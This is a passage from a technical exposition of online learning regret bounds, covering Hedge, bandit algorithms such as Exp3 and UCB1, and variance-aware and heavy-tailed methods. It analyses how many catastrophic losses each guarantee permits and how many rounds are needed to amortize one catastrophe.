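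### The lower bound for bandits

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove the factor $M$. Auer and colleagues prove that for every bandit algorithm there is a sequence of losses on which its expected regret is at least

$$\frac{M}{20}\min\{\sqrt{NT},\,T\}.$$

In the running example this is about $158M$, so the best guarantee any algorithm could offer lies between $158M$ and the $6{,}786M$ derived above.

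In the proof, the adversary secretly picks one good option at random. The other nine fail with probability 1/2 in every round, and the good one fails with probability 0.4992. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1.6 million observations of an option, but the game has only a million rounds. On average, always choosing a wrong option causes about 791 more catastrophes than always choosing the good one, and no learner can avoid more than four fifths of them.

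Even the good option fails about 499,000 times in this game, so we cannot infer from the lower bound how many catastrophes a learner must cause when one option is safe. The bound does show that every worst-case guarantee grows in proportion to $M$.

### Failures that hit every option at once

With full information, a day on which the whole network fails adds nothing to the regret, and Hedge's bound grows only with the effective loss range. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, prove that bandit learners cannot in general benefit from a small effective range. For losses between 0 and $M$, their lower bound is

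$$\frac{M}{504}\sqrt{T(N-1)},$$

and it holds even if the losses of any two options never differ by more than $0.22M\sqrt{(N-1)/T}$ within a round.

In the running example, the permitted difference is $0.00066M$, or 660 in ordinary units. If Hedge is tuned for this effective range, its bound is about $0.7M$. The lower bound for bandits is about $6M$. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore mention that a more direct analysis would raise the constant in the lower bound from 1/504 to about 1/30.

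In their proof, the adversary adds the same random amount to every option's loss in each round. This amount has a standard deviation of about $0.21M$, hundreds of times the largest difference between options. A learner that sees all ten losses can subtract one from another to cancel the shared amount, but a bandit learner sees only one loss and cannot separate the shared amount from the option's own loss. If the options are network routes, for example, a bandit learner cannot tell after a failure whether it chose a bad route or the whole network was down.

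When one option is best in every round, some full-information algorithms have regret that stops growing with the horizon. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore use the same construction to prove that their lower bound for bandits holds even in this case, so bandit regret can still grow like $\sqrt T$.

A little more information is enough to avoid this result. *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice* describes an algorithm that also observes the loss of a second, randomly chosen option after each round. It learns from the difference between the two losses, which cancels the part they share, so its regret again grows with the effective range. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir reach a similar result by giving the learner rough estimates of the losses before it chooses. But when a catastrophe affects only some options, the effective range is itself $M$, and neither method removes that factor.

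### UCB1 and the declared range

An adversary that can choose any sequence of losses is a pessimistic model of equipment failure. Suppose instead that each option's losses are drawn independently each round from a fixed distribution. An option's past average then becomes a more reliable estimate of its expected loss as observations accumulate.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse an algorithm called UCB1 for this setting. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". As Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, explains the rule, the learner first tries each option once and from then on ranks them by average reward plus a margin. For losses between 0 and $M$, this means choosing the option with the smallest value of

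$$\bar\ell_i-M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar\ell_i$ is the option's average loss so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. An option with few trials has a large margin, which gives it the benefit of the doubt.

The margin has to be proportional to $M$ because of Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent losses in a range of length $M$, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by $a$ or more is at most $e^{-2na^2/M^2}$, and the same bound holds for falling below it by $a$ or more. When $a$ is UCB1's margin, the bound is $t^{-4}$.

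Consider an option whose expected loss is higher than the best option's by a gap $\Delta$. UCB1 can prefer it only if one of the two averages is off by more than its margin, or if twice the worse option's margin is still larger than $\Delta$. Averages that far off are so improbable that, over the whole game, they add at most $\pi^2/3$ expected trials. The margin becomes small enough once

$$n_i\;\ge\;\frac{8M^2\ln T}{\Delta^2},$$

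so the expected number of trials of the worse option is at most this number plus $1+\pi^2/3$, or about 4.3.

The bound grows with the square of the declared range. If two options differ by 1 in ordinary loss and the designer declares $M=1$, the bound is about 115 trials. If the designer declares $M=1{,}000{,}000$, it is about $1.1\times10^{14}$, far beyond the horizon. The larger range also changes the algorithm's behaviour. Even if all ten options are free of catastrophes, the margins are still about 16,600 after each option has had 100,000 trials. An ordinary difference of 1 is tiny by comparison, so the learner keeps trying all ten options about equally often. If nine of them lose 1 per round and the tenth loses nothing, the learner's regret is about 900,000, nearly the same as for the cautious version of Hedge.

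Declaring a range smaller than the true one speeds up learning but invalidates the proof, because Hoeffding's inequality requires every loss to lie within the range. With $M=1$ declared, a single catastrophic loss can stop the learner from choosing an option for the rest of the game. This is useful if the option is dangerous, but if it was the safest of ten and failed by bad luck in its first trial, the learner will spend the rest of the game on worse options.

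### How many catastrophes UCB1's bound allows

Suppose that one option fails with probability $p$ in each trial and that the best option never fails. If we ignore ordinary losses, the gap is $\Delta=pM$. Inserting it into the bound cancels $M$, and the expected number of trials is at most about

$$\frac{8M^2\ln T}{(pM)^2}=\frac{8\ln T}{p^2}.$$

A fraction $p$ of these trials are catastrophes, so there are at most about $8\ln T/p$ catastrophes. Neither the number of trials nor the number of catastrophes depends on $M$, because raising the loss from a catastrophe raises the gap and the margin by the same factor. The regret is the number of catastrophes multiplied by $M$, so it is still proportional to $M$.

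For $p=0.1$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$, the bound allows about 11,050 trials of a dangerous option and 1,100 catastrophes. With nine such options, it allows about 9,900 catastrophes. UCB1 tends to keep the options' adjusted averages level, so we estimate that it would try a single dangerous option about 2,100 times and cause about 200 catastrophes, roughly a fifth of the bound.

For $p=0.001$ the bound is about 110 million trials, but the game has only a million rounds. The bound therefore doesn't rule out trying the dangerous option in every round, which would cause 1,000 catastrophes on average. UCB1 actually tries it about 90,000 times, nearly as often as each of the others, and causes about 90 catastrophes. It does so because the gap is only $0.001M$, while the margins are still about $0.017M$ at the end of the game.

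As $p$ falls from 0.1, the bound allows more catastrophes, because the number of trials grows faster than the risk per trial shrinks. The number of catastrophes allowed peaks at about 10,500, when $p$ is a little above 0.01. For smaller $p$, the game reaches its horizon before the bound takes effect.

### Margins that use the variance

UCB1's margin is wide enough for losses that vary as much as the range permits. The losses of an option that fails once in a thousand trials vary much less. Their variance is $p(1-p)M^2$, or about $0.001M^2$, while the largest possible variance is $M^2/4$. A margin based on the variance can therefore be much narrower.

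Auer and colleagues try this in UCB1-Tuned, a variant of UCB1 that estimates the variance from the losses it has seen. They compare their algorithms on problems with two or ten options, with 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. UCB1-Tuned does substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of these experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

A later algorithm, UCB-V, does have a proven bound. Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, explain that its analysis replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's. This produces a margin with two terms, one proportional to the standard deviation and one to the range. With constants left out, it is

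$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln T}{n}}+\frac{M\ln T}{n}.$$

For the option with failure probability $p$, the variance $\sigma^2$ is at most $pM^2$, so both terms fall below the gap $pM$ after about $(\ln T)/p$ trials, again up to a constant. This reduces the number of trials by a factor of order $1/p$, and the number of catastrophes is of order $\ln T$ regardless of $p$. For example, with $\ln T\approx13.8$ and a constant of 10, there would be about 140 catastrophes, and for $p=0.001$ the game would now be long enough for the required trials.

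The second term still depends on the range $M$. If an option has never failed, the standard deviation of its observed losses is close to zero, but its margin includes $M\ln T/n$. That term falls to 1 only after about 14 million trials, so variance-aware margins do not solve the problem of ordinary losses when there are only a million rounds.

### When the range is unknown

All these margins require the designer to declare $M$. Hadiji and Stoltz study a bandit learner that knows only that the payoffs have some finite range. Their algorithm combines AdaHedge with extra exploration, and its regret is still at most the length of the true range times a function of $T$ and $N$. In the running example that bound is about $48{,}600M$, nearly four times Exp3's.

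A learner that does not know the range must choose between two guarantees it could have together if it did. The first covers every set of distributions within the range and grows roughly like $\sqrt T$. The second covers a single fixed set of distributions and grows like $\ln T$ as the horizon lengthens, with a constant that depends on the gaps. At a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $\ln T$ is about 14. When the range is known, UCB1 has both guarantees, up to a logarithmic factor. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that without knowledge of the range, the product of the two growth rates must be at least of order $T$, so a learner that keeps $\sqrt T$ for the first guarantee cannot do better than $\sqrt T$ for the second.

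Hadiji and Stoltz's proof takes an option that looks inferior and adds a very rare, enormous payoff that makes it the best. A learner that cannot rule out such payoffs has to keep going back to inferior options to look for them. In terms of losses, such a payoff is a loss far below the usual minimum, whereas a catastrophe is a loss far above the usual maximum. Hadiji and Stoltz cite earlier work that achieves $\ln T$ regret when only the upper end of the payoffs is known. A designer who knows that losses never fall below 0 can therefore get $\ln T$ regret without knowing how bad the worst loss can be. The learner has no reason to search for rare catastrophes in options it already avoids, and if its preferred option has one, it will find out by incurring the loss.

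### Learning about a rare catastrophe by trial

A learner that knew in advance that one option never fails could do much better than UCB1. It could drop every option at its first failure, so it would have at most nine catastrophes, one for each dangerous option. To have fewer, it would have to recognize a dangerous option without seeing it fail.

If catastrophes are the only difference between the options, a learner with bandit feedback cannot identify a dangerous option before it fails. Until its first failure, an option that fails with probability $p$ has exactly the same record as a safe one, so the learner must treat the two alike. The average number of trials up to and including the first failure is $1/p$, which is 10 for $p=0.1$ and 1,000 for $p=0.001$. A smaller $p$ delays the discovery, but the learner still has to suffer one catastrophe of the same size to make it.

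The learner can limit the risk by stopping after $n$ trials. The probability that it has seen a failure by then is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and this is also the probability that it has caused a catastrophe. A test that detects the danger with 95 per cent probability causes a catastrophe with 95 per cent probability. With $n=1/p$ trials and small $p$, both are about 63 per cent.

Never trying the option avoids the risk but can also increase the total loss. If the option was safe and would have reduced the loss by 1 per round, then avoiding it for a million rounds adds 1,000,000 to the total loss, as much as one catastrophe.

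A long record without failures is weak evidence when $M$ is this large. After $n$ trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. To keep the expected loss from catastrophes within the tolerance of 0.01 per round, $p$ must be at most $0.01/M$, or one in a hundred million. Establishing that takes about 300 million trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of rounds in the game.

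## Lower bounds, and sharper bounds when large losses are rare

A learner with full information sees the losses of options it doesn't choose, so it can discover that an option is dangerous without causing a catastrophe. Hedge's bound still allows more than a thousand catastrophes in the running example. If one of the ten options never fails, a better algorithm can lower that number to about 1.93. No algorithm can guarantee fewer, and none can remove the factor $M$ from the regret.

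### The coin-flip lower bound

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, study a forecaster who predicts each morning whether it will rain, after hearing the predictions of $N$ experts. For losses between 0 and 1, they show that the smallest regret any algorithm can guarantee is

$$(1+o(1))\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a correction that vanishes as $N$ and $T$ both grow. Multiplied by $M$, this is Hedge's bound.

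The proof that no algorithm does better uses an adversary that tosses a fair coin for each option in each round to assign a loss of $M$ or 0. Past losses then carry no information about future ones, so every learner has an expected total loss of $MT/2$. Each fixed option has the same expected total, but regret is measured against the option whose total turns out lowest. An option's total has a standard deviation of $M\sqrt T/2$, or $500M$ in the running example. The lowest of ten such totals is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so every learner has an expected regret of about $769M$. For large $N$, the lowest total is on average about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean, so the expected regret is about $M\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

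The lower bound is 72 per cent of Hedge's bound with ten options and 87 per cent with 1,000. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) contains a version for finite games with the same leading constant, but its correction terms make the formula negative for ten options. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls such close agreement between upper and lower bounds "an extremely rare case".

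Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also construct the optimal strategy for their forecaster. Each morning the forecaster calculates how much the best expert would lose on average if coin flips decided the remaining weather and the experts' predictions were as unfavorable to the forecaster as possible. It then picks the prediction that leaves it equally well placed whether or not it rains. This takes too much computation for practical use, and in large games the gain over a simple weighting algorithm is negligible.

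As with the lower bound for bandits, even the best option fails about 499,000 times in this game, so the result does not establish how many catastrophes a learner must cause when one option is safe.

### What a learner must lose before it knows anything

Suppose the adversary picks one option at random to be safe. In the first round the other nine lose $M$, and in every later round all ten options have equal losses. The learner has to set its first weights before seeing any loss, so on average over the random pick it has a weight of $1/N$ on the safe option. Its expected regret is

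$$M\Big(1-\frac1N\Big),$$

or 900,000 in the running example. The later rounds add nothing to the regret, so the figure is the same whether the game lasts one round or a million. Since this is an average over the ten possible positions of the safe option, every learner has at least one position where its regret is that high. Equal weights give exactly $0.9M$ at all ten, so no learner can improve on them in this game.

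The adversary can do more damage over several rounds. In each round it strikes a random half of the options that have not yet failed. Options that have failed once go on failing in every round, because otherwise the learner could take refuge in them. The learner then has an expected loss of at least $M/2$ per round. If $N$ is a power of two, one option is left after $\log_2N$ rounds, and that option has lost nothing. So

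$$R_T\;\ge\;\frac M2\log_2N.$$

With 16 options, this is two catastrophes in four rounds. For ten options, the formula gives about $1.66M$, although ten cannot be halved repeatedly without a remainder.

Striking one option at a time is worse still for the learner. When $n$ options survive, a random strike costs it at least $M/n$ in expectation. As $n$ falls from $N$ to 2, the total becomes

$$M\Big(\frac1N+\frac1{N-1}+\dots+\frac12\Big),$$

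which is $1.93M$ for ten options.

If one option never fails and we ignore ordinary losses, this figure is exact. A learner can drop each option at its first failure and spread its weight equally over the remaining options. If $k$ of $n$ remaining options fail in the same round, it loses $Mk/n$, which is no more than it would have lost had they failed one after another. Its total loss therefore never exceeds the sum above. This rule depends on having a safe option. In the repeating order of failures described earlier, a learner that behaved almost this way had a regret of nearly 193,000 catastrophes.

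The sum exceeds 1 when there are four or more options. Even if the designer is certain that one of them is perfectly safe, a worst-case guarantee is then vacuous for catastrophes unless the learner has further information.

### First-order bounds

Hedge's bound depends only on the number of options, the number of rounds and the loss range. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* calls such a bound zero-order, and *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) calls it "zeroth-order". In a first-order bound, the main term depends on how much the best option actually loses. Freund and Schapire proved the first one for Hedge, using a proof that differs from the earlier one in a single step.

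Write the learning rate as $\eta=c/M$. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

$$e^{-c\ell/M}\;\le\;1-(1-e^{-c})\frac{\ell}{M}.$$

Using this line instead of Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\;\le\;-(1-e^{-c})\frac{\hat\ell_t}{M}.$$

The lower estimate from the earlier proof is still $-cL^*/M-\ln N$, where $L^*$ is the best option's total loss. Adding up the rounds and comparing the two estimates, we get

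$$\sum_t\hat\ell_t\;\le\;\frac{cL^*+M\ln N}{1-e^{-c}}.$$

The number of rounds no longer appears in the bound. Hoeffding's lemma adds a term of $\eta M^2/8$ in every round, even when there is no loss, whereas the error from the straight-line approximation is small when the losses are small.

If the best option loses nothing, a very large $c$ brings the right-hand side down to $M\ln N$. This is $2.30M$ in the running example, not far above the exact $1.93M$. If $L^*$ is not zero but the designer knows it, a suitable $c$ limits the learner's total loss to

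$$L^*+\sqrt{2ML^*\ln N}+M\ln N.$$

A known upper limit on $L^*$ can take its place under the root.

Suppose the designer knows that one option never has a catastrophe, but not which one. That option loses at most 1 per round, so $L^*$ is at most a million, which equals $M$. The regret is then at most $2.15M+2.30M=4.45M$, compared with $1{,}073M$ for the zero-order bound. Adding $L^*$ gives a total loss of at most about $5.45M$, so the learner causes at most about 5.45 catastrophes in expectation. This result uses a much higher learning rate than before, so one catastrophe removes about two thirds of an option's raw weight instead of 0.4 per cent.

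A designer who doesn't know an upper limit on $L^*$ can guess one and restart the algorithm with a larger guess whenever the best option's total loss exceeds it. According to *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, restarting multiplies the last term by a factor of order $\ln(MT)$, but a learning rate that adjusts gradually avoids this extra factor.

For the rain forecaster, with losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a slightly better bound of $\sqrt{L^*\ln N}+\tfrac12\log_2N$. If one expert is perfect, $L^*=0$ and the bound is $\tfrac12\log_2N$, exactly the loss that the halving adversary can force. The forecaster does better than Hedge because it can choose any probability of rain, while Hedge's loss is always a weighted average of the options' losses.

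First-order bounds loosen when failures hit every option at once. If the whole network fails on 100 days, $L^*$ rises by $100M$ and the middle term grows to more than $21M$, although the regret does not change. De Rooij and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the smallest loss in each round from every option's loss before computing $L^*$.

### Second-order bounds and the additive term

A second-order bound depends on squared losses. One of the algorithms in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, called Prod, multiplies an option's raw weight by $1-\eta\ell$ instead of $e^{-\eta\ell}$. If $Q$ is a known limit on the sum of the best option's squared losses, Prod's regret is at most the larger of

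$$2\sqrt{Q\ln N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad4M\ln N.$$

For an option that loses 1 in every round, $Q$ is a million. The first expression is then only 3,035, compared with over two million for the middle term of the first-order bound. But the second expression is 9.2 million, so the bound as a whole is worse.

Other second-order bounds use the variance of the losses under the learner's own weights. Hoeffding's lemma assumes the largest possible variance, $M^2/4$, in every round. If a single option fails and the learner has a weight of $p$ on it, the variance that round is only about $p(1-p)M^2$. A learner that has already moved nearly all its weight elsewhere therefore pays little for further failures of that option. With $V$ for the sum of these variances over all rounds, a version of Hedge with a variance-based learning rate has regret of at most

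$$4\sqrt{V\ln N}+2M\ln N+\frac M2$$

if the designer knows $M$. For AdaHedge, de Rooij and colleagues prove

$$2\sqrt{V\ln N}+M\Big(\frac43\ln N+2\Big),$$

where $M$ is the largest range that has occurred in any round so far.

The table gives the two parts of each bound in ordinary units, assuming that the best option loses at most 1 per round. The main term is calculated for a game without catastrophes.

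| Bound | Main term | Additive term |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, first-order | 2,146,000 | 2,303,000 |
| Prod (the larger term counts) | 3,035 | 9,210,000 |
| Hedge with variance-based learning rate | 3,035 | 5,105,000 |
| AdaHedge | 1,517 | 5,070,000 after a catastrophe, otherwise about 5 |

Researchers usually call the additive term "lower-order" because it does not grow with the horizon $T$, whereas the main term can grow like $\sqrt T$. The name fits when $M=1$, where AdaHedge's additive term is about 5 and its main term about 1,500. When $M$ is a million, the additive term is more than 3,000 times the main term. Sharper analysis has shrunk the main term, which covers ordinary losses, but catastrophic losses enter the bound through the additive term.

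For Prod and the version of Hedge with a variance-based learning rate, the additive term comes from a limit on the learning rate. Their proofs use quadratic approximations that require $\eta M$ to be at most 1/2 for Prod and at most 1 for Hedge. The term for slow learning in the Hedge bound was $\ln N/\eta$, which is at least $M\ln N$ if $\eta$ cannot exceed $1/M$. AdaHedge has no such limit, and its learning rate starts at infinity. The proof by de Rooij and colleagues has to allow for an approximation error of up to $M$ in a single round before the algorithm can lower the rate, which leaves a term proportional to $M$. A different proof might reduce the constant but could not eliminate the term, because every learner can be forced to a regret of $1.93M$ with ten options.

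A catastrophe also raises $V$ when it happens. If one option fails while the learner has a weight of 0.1 on it, $V$ grows by $0.09M^2$, and AdaHedge's main term rises from 1,517 to about 910,000. The actual regret in a single run can exceed the expected regret. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* bounds this excess, with probability $1-\delta$, by a term of order $\sqrt{V\ln(T/\delta)}+M\ln(T/\delta)$. For 99 per cent confidence over a million rounds, the second part alone is of order $18M$.

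More recent bounds still depend on the range. Freund and colleagues prove a second-order bound for a variant of the algorithm NormalHedge. The bound has no separate additive term, but the expression under its square root includes a starting value proportional to $M^2\ln N$. With their constants, the bound in the running example is about $600M$ even if $V$ is zero.

### Losses without a ceiling

All these bounds grow with the largest possible loss $M$, however improbable that loss is. Moulin and colleagues therefore assume no maximum loss, only that the expected square of each loss, given everything that has happened so far, is at most some number $\theta$. This allows a loss of any size if it is rare enough.

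Moulin and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the supposedly lower-order term can exceed the main term. In their construction, each of the $NT$ losses in the game is the sum of an ordinary component and a rare part, which is $\sqrt{NT}$ with probability $1/(NT)$ and otherwise zero. The expected square of the rare part is 1. With ten options and a million rounds, the rare loss is 3,162 and has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once, so the largest loss in the game is about 2,000 on average. The main term, $\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$ with $\theta=1$, is about 1,500. With 1,000 options, the largest loss averages about 20,000, but the main term is only about 2,600. Moulin and colleagues also argue that the existing algorithms do perform this badly, so a more careful analysis would not fix the problem.

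Their own algorithms shrink extreme losses separately for each option and leave some out of the weight update altogether. The regret is then of order

$$\sqrt{\theta T\ln N},$$

with no term for the largest loss, and the designer does not need to know $\theta$.

The bound's usefulness for catastrophes depends on their probability. If each option fails catastrophically with probability $q$ in each round, and we ignore ordinary losses, then $\theta=qM^2$ and the bound is of order $M\sqrt{qT\ln N}$. For $q=0.001$ this is about $48M$, the loss from 48 catastrophes, whereas a learner choosing such options in every round could expect 1,000 catastrophes.

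The bound no longer helps when catastrophes are rarer. If no option fails with probability above $q$, any learner causes at most $qT$ expected catastrophes, even if it ignores all feedback. That number is smaller than $\sqrt{qT\ln N}$ whenever $qT$ is below $\ln N$, which is 2.3 here. With $q$ at one in a million, the assumption alone limits the learner to one expected catastrophe, while the bound allows about 1.5, leaving out its constant. With $q$ at one in $10^{12}$, the bound falls to 0.0015 catastrophes, but the assumption guarantees at most 0.000001. A small $\theta$ means few catastrophes only because the designer has assumed that even the most dangerous option almost never fails. If the adversary can cause a catastrophe in any round, $\theta$ is $M^2$ and the bound returns to order $M\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

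Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, weaken the assumption further. They limit the expected value of $|\ell|^{1+\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $\alpha=1$ gives the expected square again. The best achievable regret is then of order

$$(\theta T)^{\frac1{1+\alpha}}(\ln N)^{\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}}.$$

The algorithms of Moulin and colleagues do not reach this rate when $\alpha$ is below 1. They leave a rare, huge loss out of the weight update but still count its square when setting the learning rate, so they adjust too little to later losses. Shibukawa and Ito's algorithm measures large losses by their size instead of their square, and reaches the best rate without needing $\alpha$ or $\theta$ as inputs. For catastrophes of probability $q$, $\theta$ is $qM^{1+\alpha}$, and for any $\alpha$ the bound is still below the $qTM$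 of a learner that ignores feedback only if $qT$ exceeds $\ln N$.

### The same floor without an adversary

The one-round floor of $0.9M$ applies whenever nine of ten options are dangerous and the learner has no information about which one is safe. It doesn't require malice or knowledge of the learner's algorithm, so it can apply to accidents even if an adversary who eliminates options one by one is far too pessimistic a model of them.

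Shibukawa and Ito prove a lower bound in which the losses are purely random. One option never loses anything, and each of the others loses $M$ with probability $q$ in each round, independently of everything else. As under bandit feedback, only a failure distinguishes a dangerous option from the safe one. For every learner there is a position of the safe option at which the regret is at least

$$\frac{M\ln N}{128},$$

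provided that $q$ is at most 1/8 and the game lasts at least $\ln N/(8q)$ rounds. In the running example this is only $0.018M$, but the small constant comes from the general method of proof. For ten options we can compute the value directly. When $q$ is small, failures almost always come one at a time, and with $n$ options left, the next failure costs the learner $M/n$ on average. The total is again $M(\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac12)$, or $1.93M$, if the game is long enough for all nine dangerous options to fail.

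Making catastrophes rarer only delays them, until $q$ is so small that some of the dangerous options never fail within the horizon. When $q$ is one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes over a million rounds is about 0.83.

The objection is stronger against the assumption that nine of the ten options are dangerous. If only one is dangerous, a learner that weights the options equally has a one-in-ten chance of choosing that option when it first fails. The learner can then drop it, so the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1. With six dangerous options the expected number is 0.85, and with seven it is 1.10.

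## How many rounds it takes to amortize one catastrophe

Since the useful bounds are sublinear, the average regret in a long enough game falls below any tolerance the designer chooses, however large $M$ is. In that sense a learner can amortize a catastrophe by spreading its loss over so many rounds that the share per round is negligible. The number of rounds needed depends mainly on what the designer assumes about further catastrophes. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten times the 0.01 used earlier, it ranges from ten million to more than a hundred trillion.

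### Three horizons

The simplest calculation assumes that the learner causes exactly one catastrophe and otherwise does as well as the comparator. Its regret is then $M$, and the average $M/T$ reaches the tolerance at

$$T=\frac M\varepsilon=10^7.$$

After the million rounds of the running example, the average regret would still be 1. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on no second catastrophe happening in ten million rounds, which is what a designer would want a theorem to prove.

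Hedge's worst-case bound needs no such assumption. Divided by $T$, it is $M\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$, and this falls to $\varepsilon$ at

$$T=\frac{M^2\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}\approx1.2\times10^{14}.$$

That is more than ten million times as long. The cost of a catastrophe now enters as a square, because the bound allows more catastrophes as the game goes on. After $T$ rounds it allows $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ of them, and each takes $M/\varepsilon$ rounds to amortize, so

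$$T=\frac M\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt T$ and squaring gives the horizon above. By then the learner may have caused 11.5 million more catastrophes than the comparator, an average of one extra catastrophe every ten million rounds.

No algorithm can avoid the squared dependence on $M/\varepsilon$. In the coin-flip game, every learner with ten options has an expected regret of about $0.77M\sqrt T$, so any worst-case guarantee requires at least $5.9\times10^{13}$ rounds, about half of Hedge's figure. The average of $T$ fair tosses between 0 and $M$ typically differs from its mean by $M/(2\sqrt T)$, so reducing that difference to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ tosses.

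If only one round is catastrophic, second-order bounds bring the horizon back to a multiple of $M/\varepsilon$. Suppose some options lose $M$ in that round and the others lose nothing, while all other losses lie between 0 and 1. The variance bound that de Rooij and colleagues prove for AdaHedge is largest when the learner has half its weight on the failing options. The variance in that round is then $M^2/4$, so the main term is $M\sqrt{\ln N}$, or $1.52M$. The additive term is $5.07M$, and the ordinary rounds add almost nothing. The regret is therefore at most about $6.6M$, and the horizon is $6.6\times10^7$ rounds.

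Another of their bounds does not depend on the learner's own weights. If the option that is best overall also has the smallest loss in every round, that bound is $M(\tfrac{16}{3}\ln N+2)$ and the horizon is $1.4\times10^8$ rounds. If its loss can exceed the smallest loss in a round by up to 1, the horizon can reach about $1.2\times10^9$. A hundred million rounds is therefore a reasonable rough estimate when one option is clearly best, but the choice of theorem and data can change it by a factor of ten.

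Some of the excess over $M$ comes from how AdaHedge reacts to a catastrophe. Suppose nine of the ten options fail in the first round. The learning rate drops from infinity to about $2.6/M$, and in the second round AdaHedge still has 41 per cent of its weight on the nine options that failed. De Rooij and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can follow a few difficult early rounds. The lower learning rate makes the weights more even, which can increase the approximation error in later rounds and lower the rate further.

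Their FlipFlop algorithm guards against this by alternating between AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader, a rule that puts all its weight on the option with the smallest total loss so far. FlipFlop's regret is at most $4.64M$ plus 5.64 times the regret of Follow-the-Leader. If Follow-the-Leader's regret would come almost entirely from one catastrophe, this bound comes to $10.3M$, which takes about $10^8$ rounds to amortize. Follow-the-Leader alone would need only $10^7$. But if two options alternate in losing 1, Follow-the-Leader can pick the wrong one every time, and its average regret then stays near 0.5 forever.

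The horizon scales with $M^2$ again if catastrophic rounds keep occurring. With $c$ of them, AdaHedge's bound is about $M(\sqrt{c\ln N}+5.07)$, so a hundred such rounds raise the horizon only to $2\times10^8$. But if they make up a fixed fraction $q$ of all rounds, $c$ grows with $T$ and the horizon is about $qM^2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, which is $2.3\times10^{11}$ for $q=0.001$.

Bandit feedback and steep losses lengthen the worst-case horizon further. The horizon is $4.6\times10^{15}$ rounds under the simpler of the two Exp3 bounds, $M\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$, and $1.6\times10^{16}$ with the constant that Auer and colleagues published. For gradient descent, the horizon is $(DG/\varepsilon)^2$, which is $10^{16}$ rounds for the cliff on the last tenth of the dial and would be $10^{20}$ for a cliff one thousandth of the dial wide.

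| Guarantee | Rounds for $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Rounds for $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain arithmetic, exactly one catastrophe | $10^7$ | $10^8$ |
| AdaHedge, one catastrophic round | $6.6\times10^7$ | $6.6\times10^8$ |
| Hedge, any losses up to $M$ | $1.2\times10^{14}$ | $1.2\times10^{16}$ |
| Exp3, any losses up to $M$ | $4.6\times10^{15}$ | $4.6\times10^{17}$ |
| Gradient descent with the cliff | $10^{16}$ | $10^{18}$ |

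### Realised losses

The bounds in the table limit only the expected loss. If the learner puts a weight of 0.01 on a failing option, its expected loss is 10,000, which takes 100,000 rounds to amortize. But in one run out of a hundred the learner picks that option and needs the full ten million rounds, while in the rest it has no catastrophe to amortize.

To cover a single run of Hedge, the bound needs an extra term. Let $D_t$ be the realised loss in round $t$ minus the expected loss. Given everything that happened before, $D_t$ is zero on average and stays within an interval of length $M$. Hoeffding's lemma therefore applies to each round in turn, even though the rounds are not independent, and for any $s>0$

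$$\mathbb E\,e^{s(D_1+\dots+D_T)}\;\le\;e^{s^2M^2T/8}.$$

Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on the probability that the sum reaches some level $a$. That probability is at most $e^{-sa+s^2M^2T/8}$, and the best choice, $s=4a/(M^2T)$, reduces it to $e^{-2a^2/(M^2T)}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$, the probability of failure that the designer accepts, and solving for $a$ gives the extra term. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the realised regret is at most

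$$M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}+M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

For 99 per cent confidence in the running example, the second term is $1{,}517M$, more than the $1{,}073M$ of the original bound. The horizon becomes

$$T=\frac{M^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln N}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)^2\approx6.7\times10^{14},$$

nearly six times as long as before. Further confidence is cheap by comparison, since a failure probability of one in a million only doubles this to $1.4\times10^{15}$.

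If only one round is catastrophic, the learner needs far fewer extra rounds. It can lose at most $M$ in that round, however unlucky its draw, so its realised regret exceeds its expected regret by at most $M$ plus a negligible amount from the ordinary rounds. AdaHedge's horizon rises from $6.6\times10^7$ to about $7.6\times10^7$.

### Robotaxi rides as a yardstick

Real systems already make tens of millions of comparable decisions. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and had passed 20 million in total by February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

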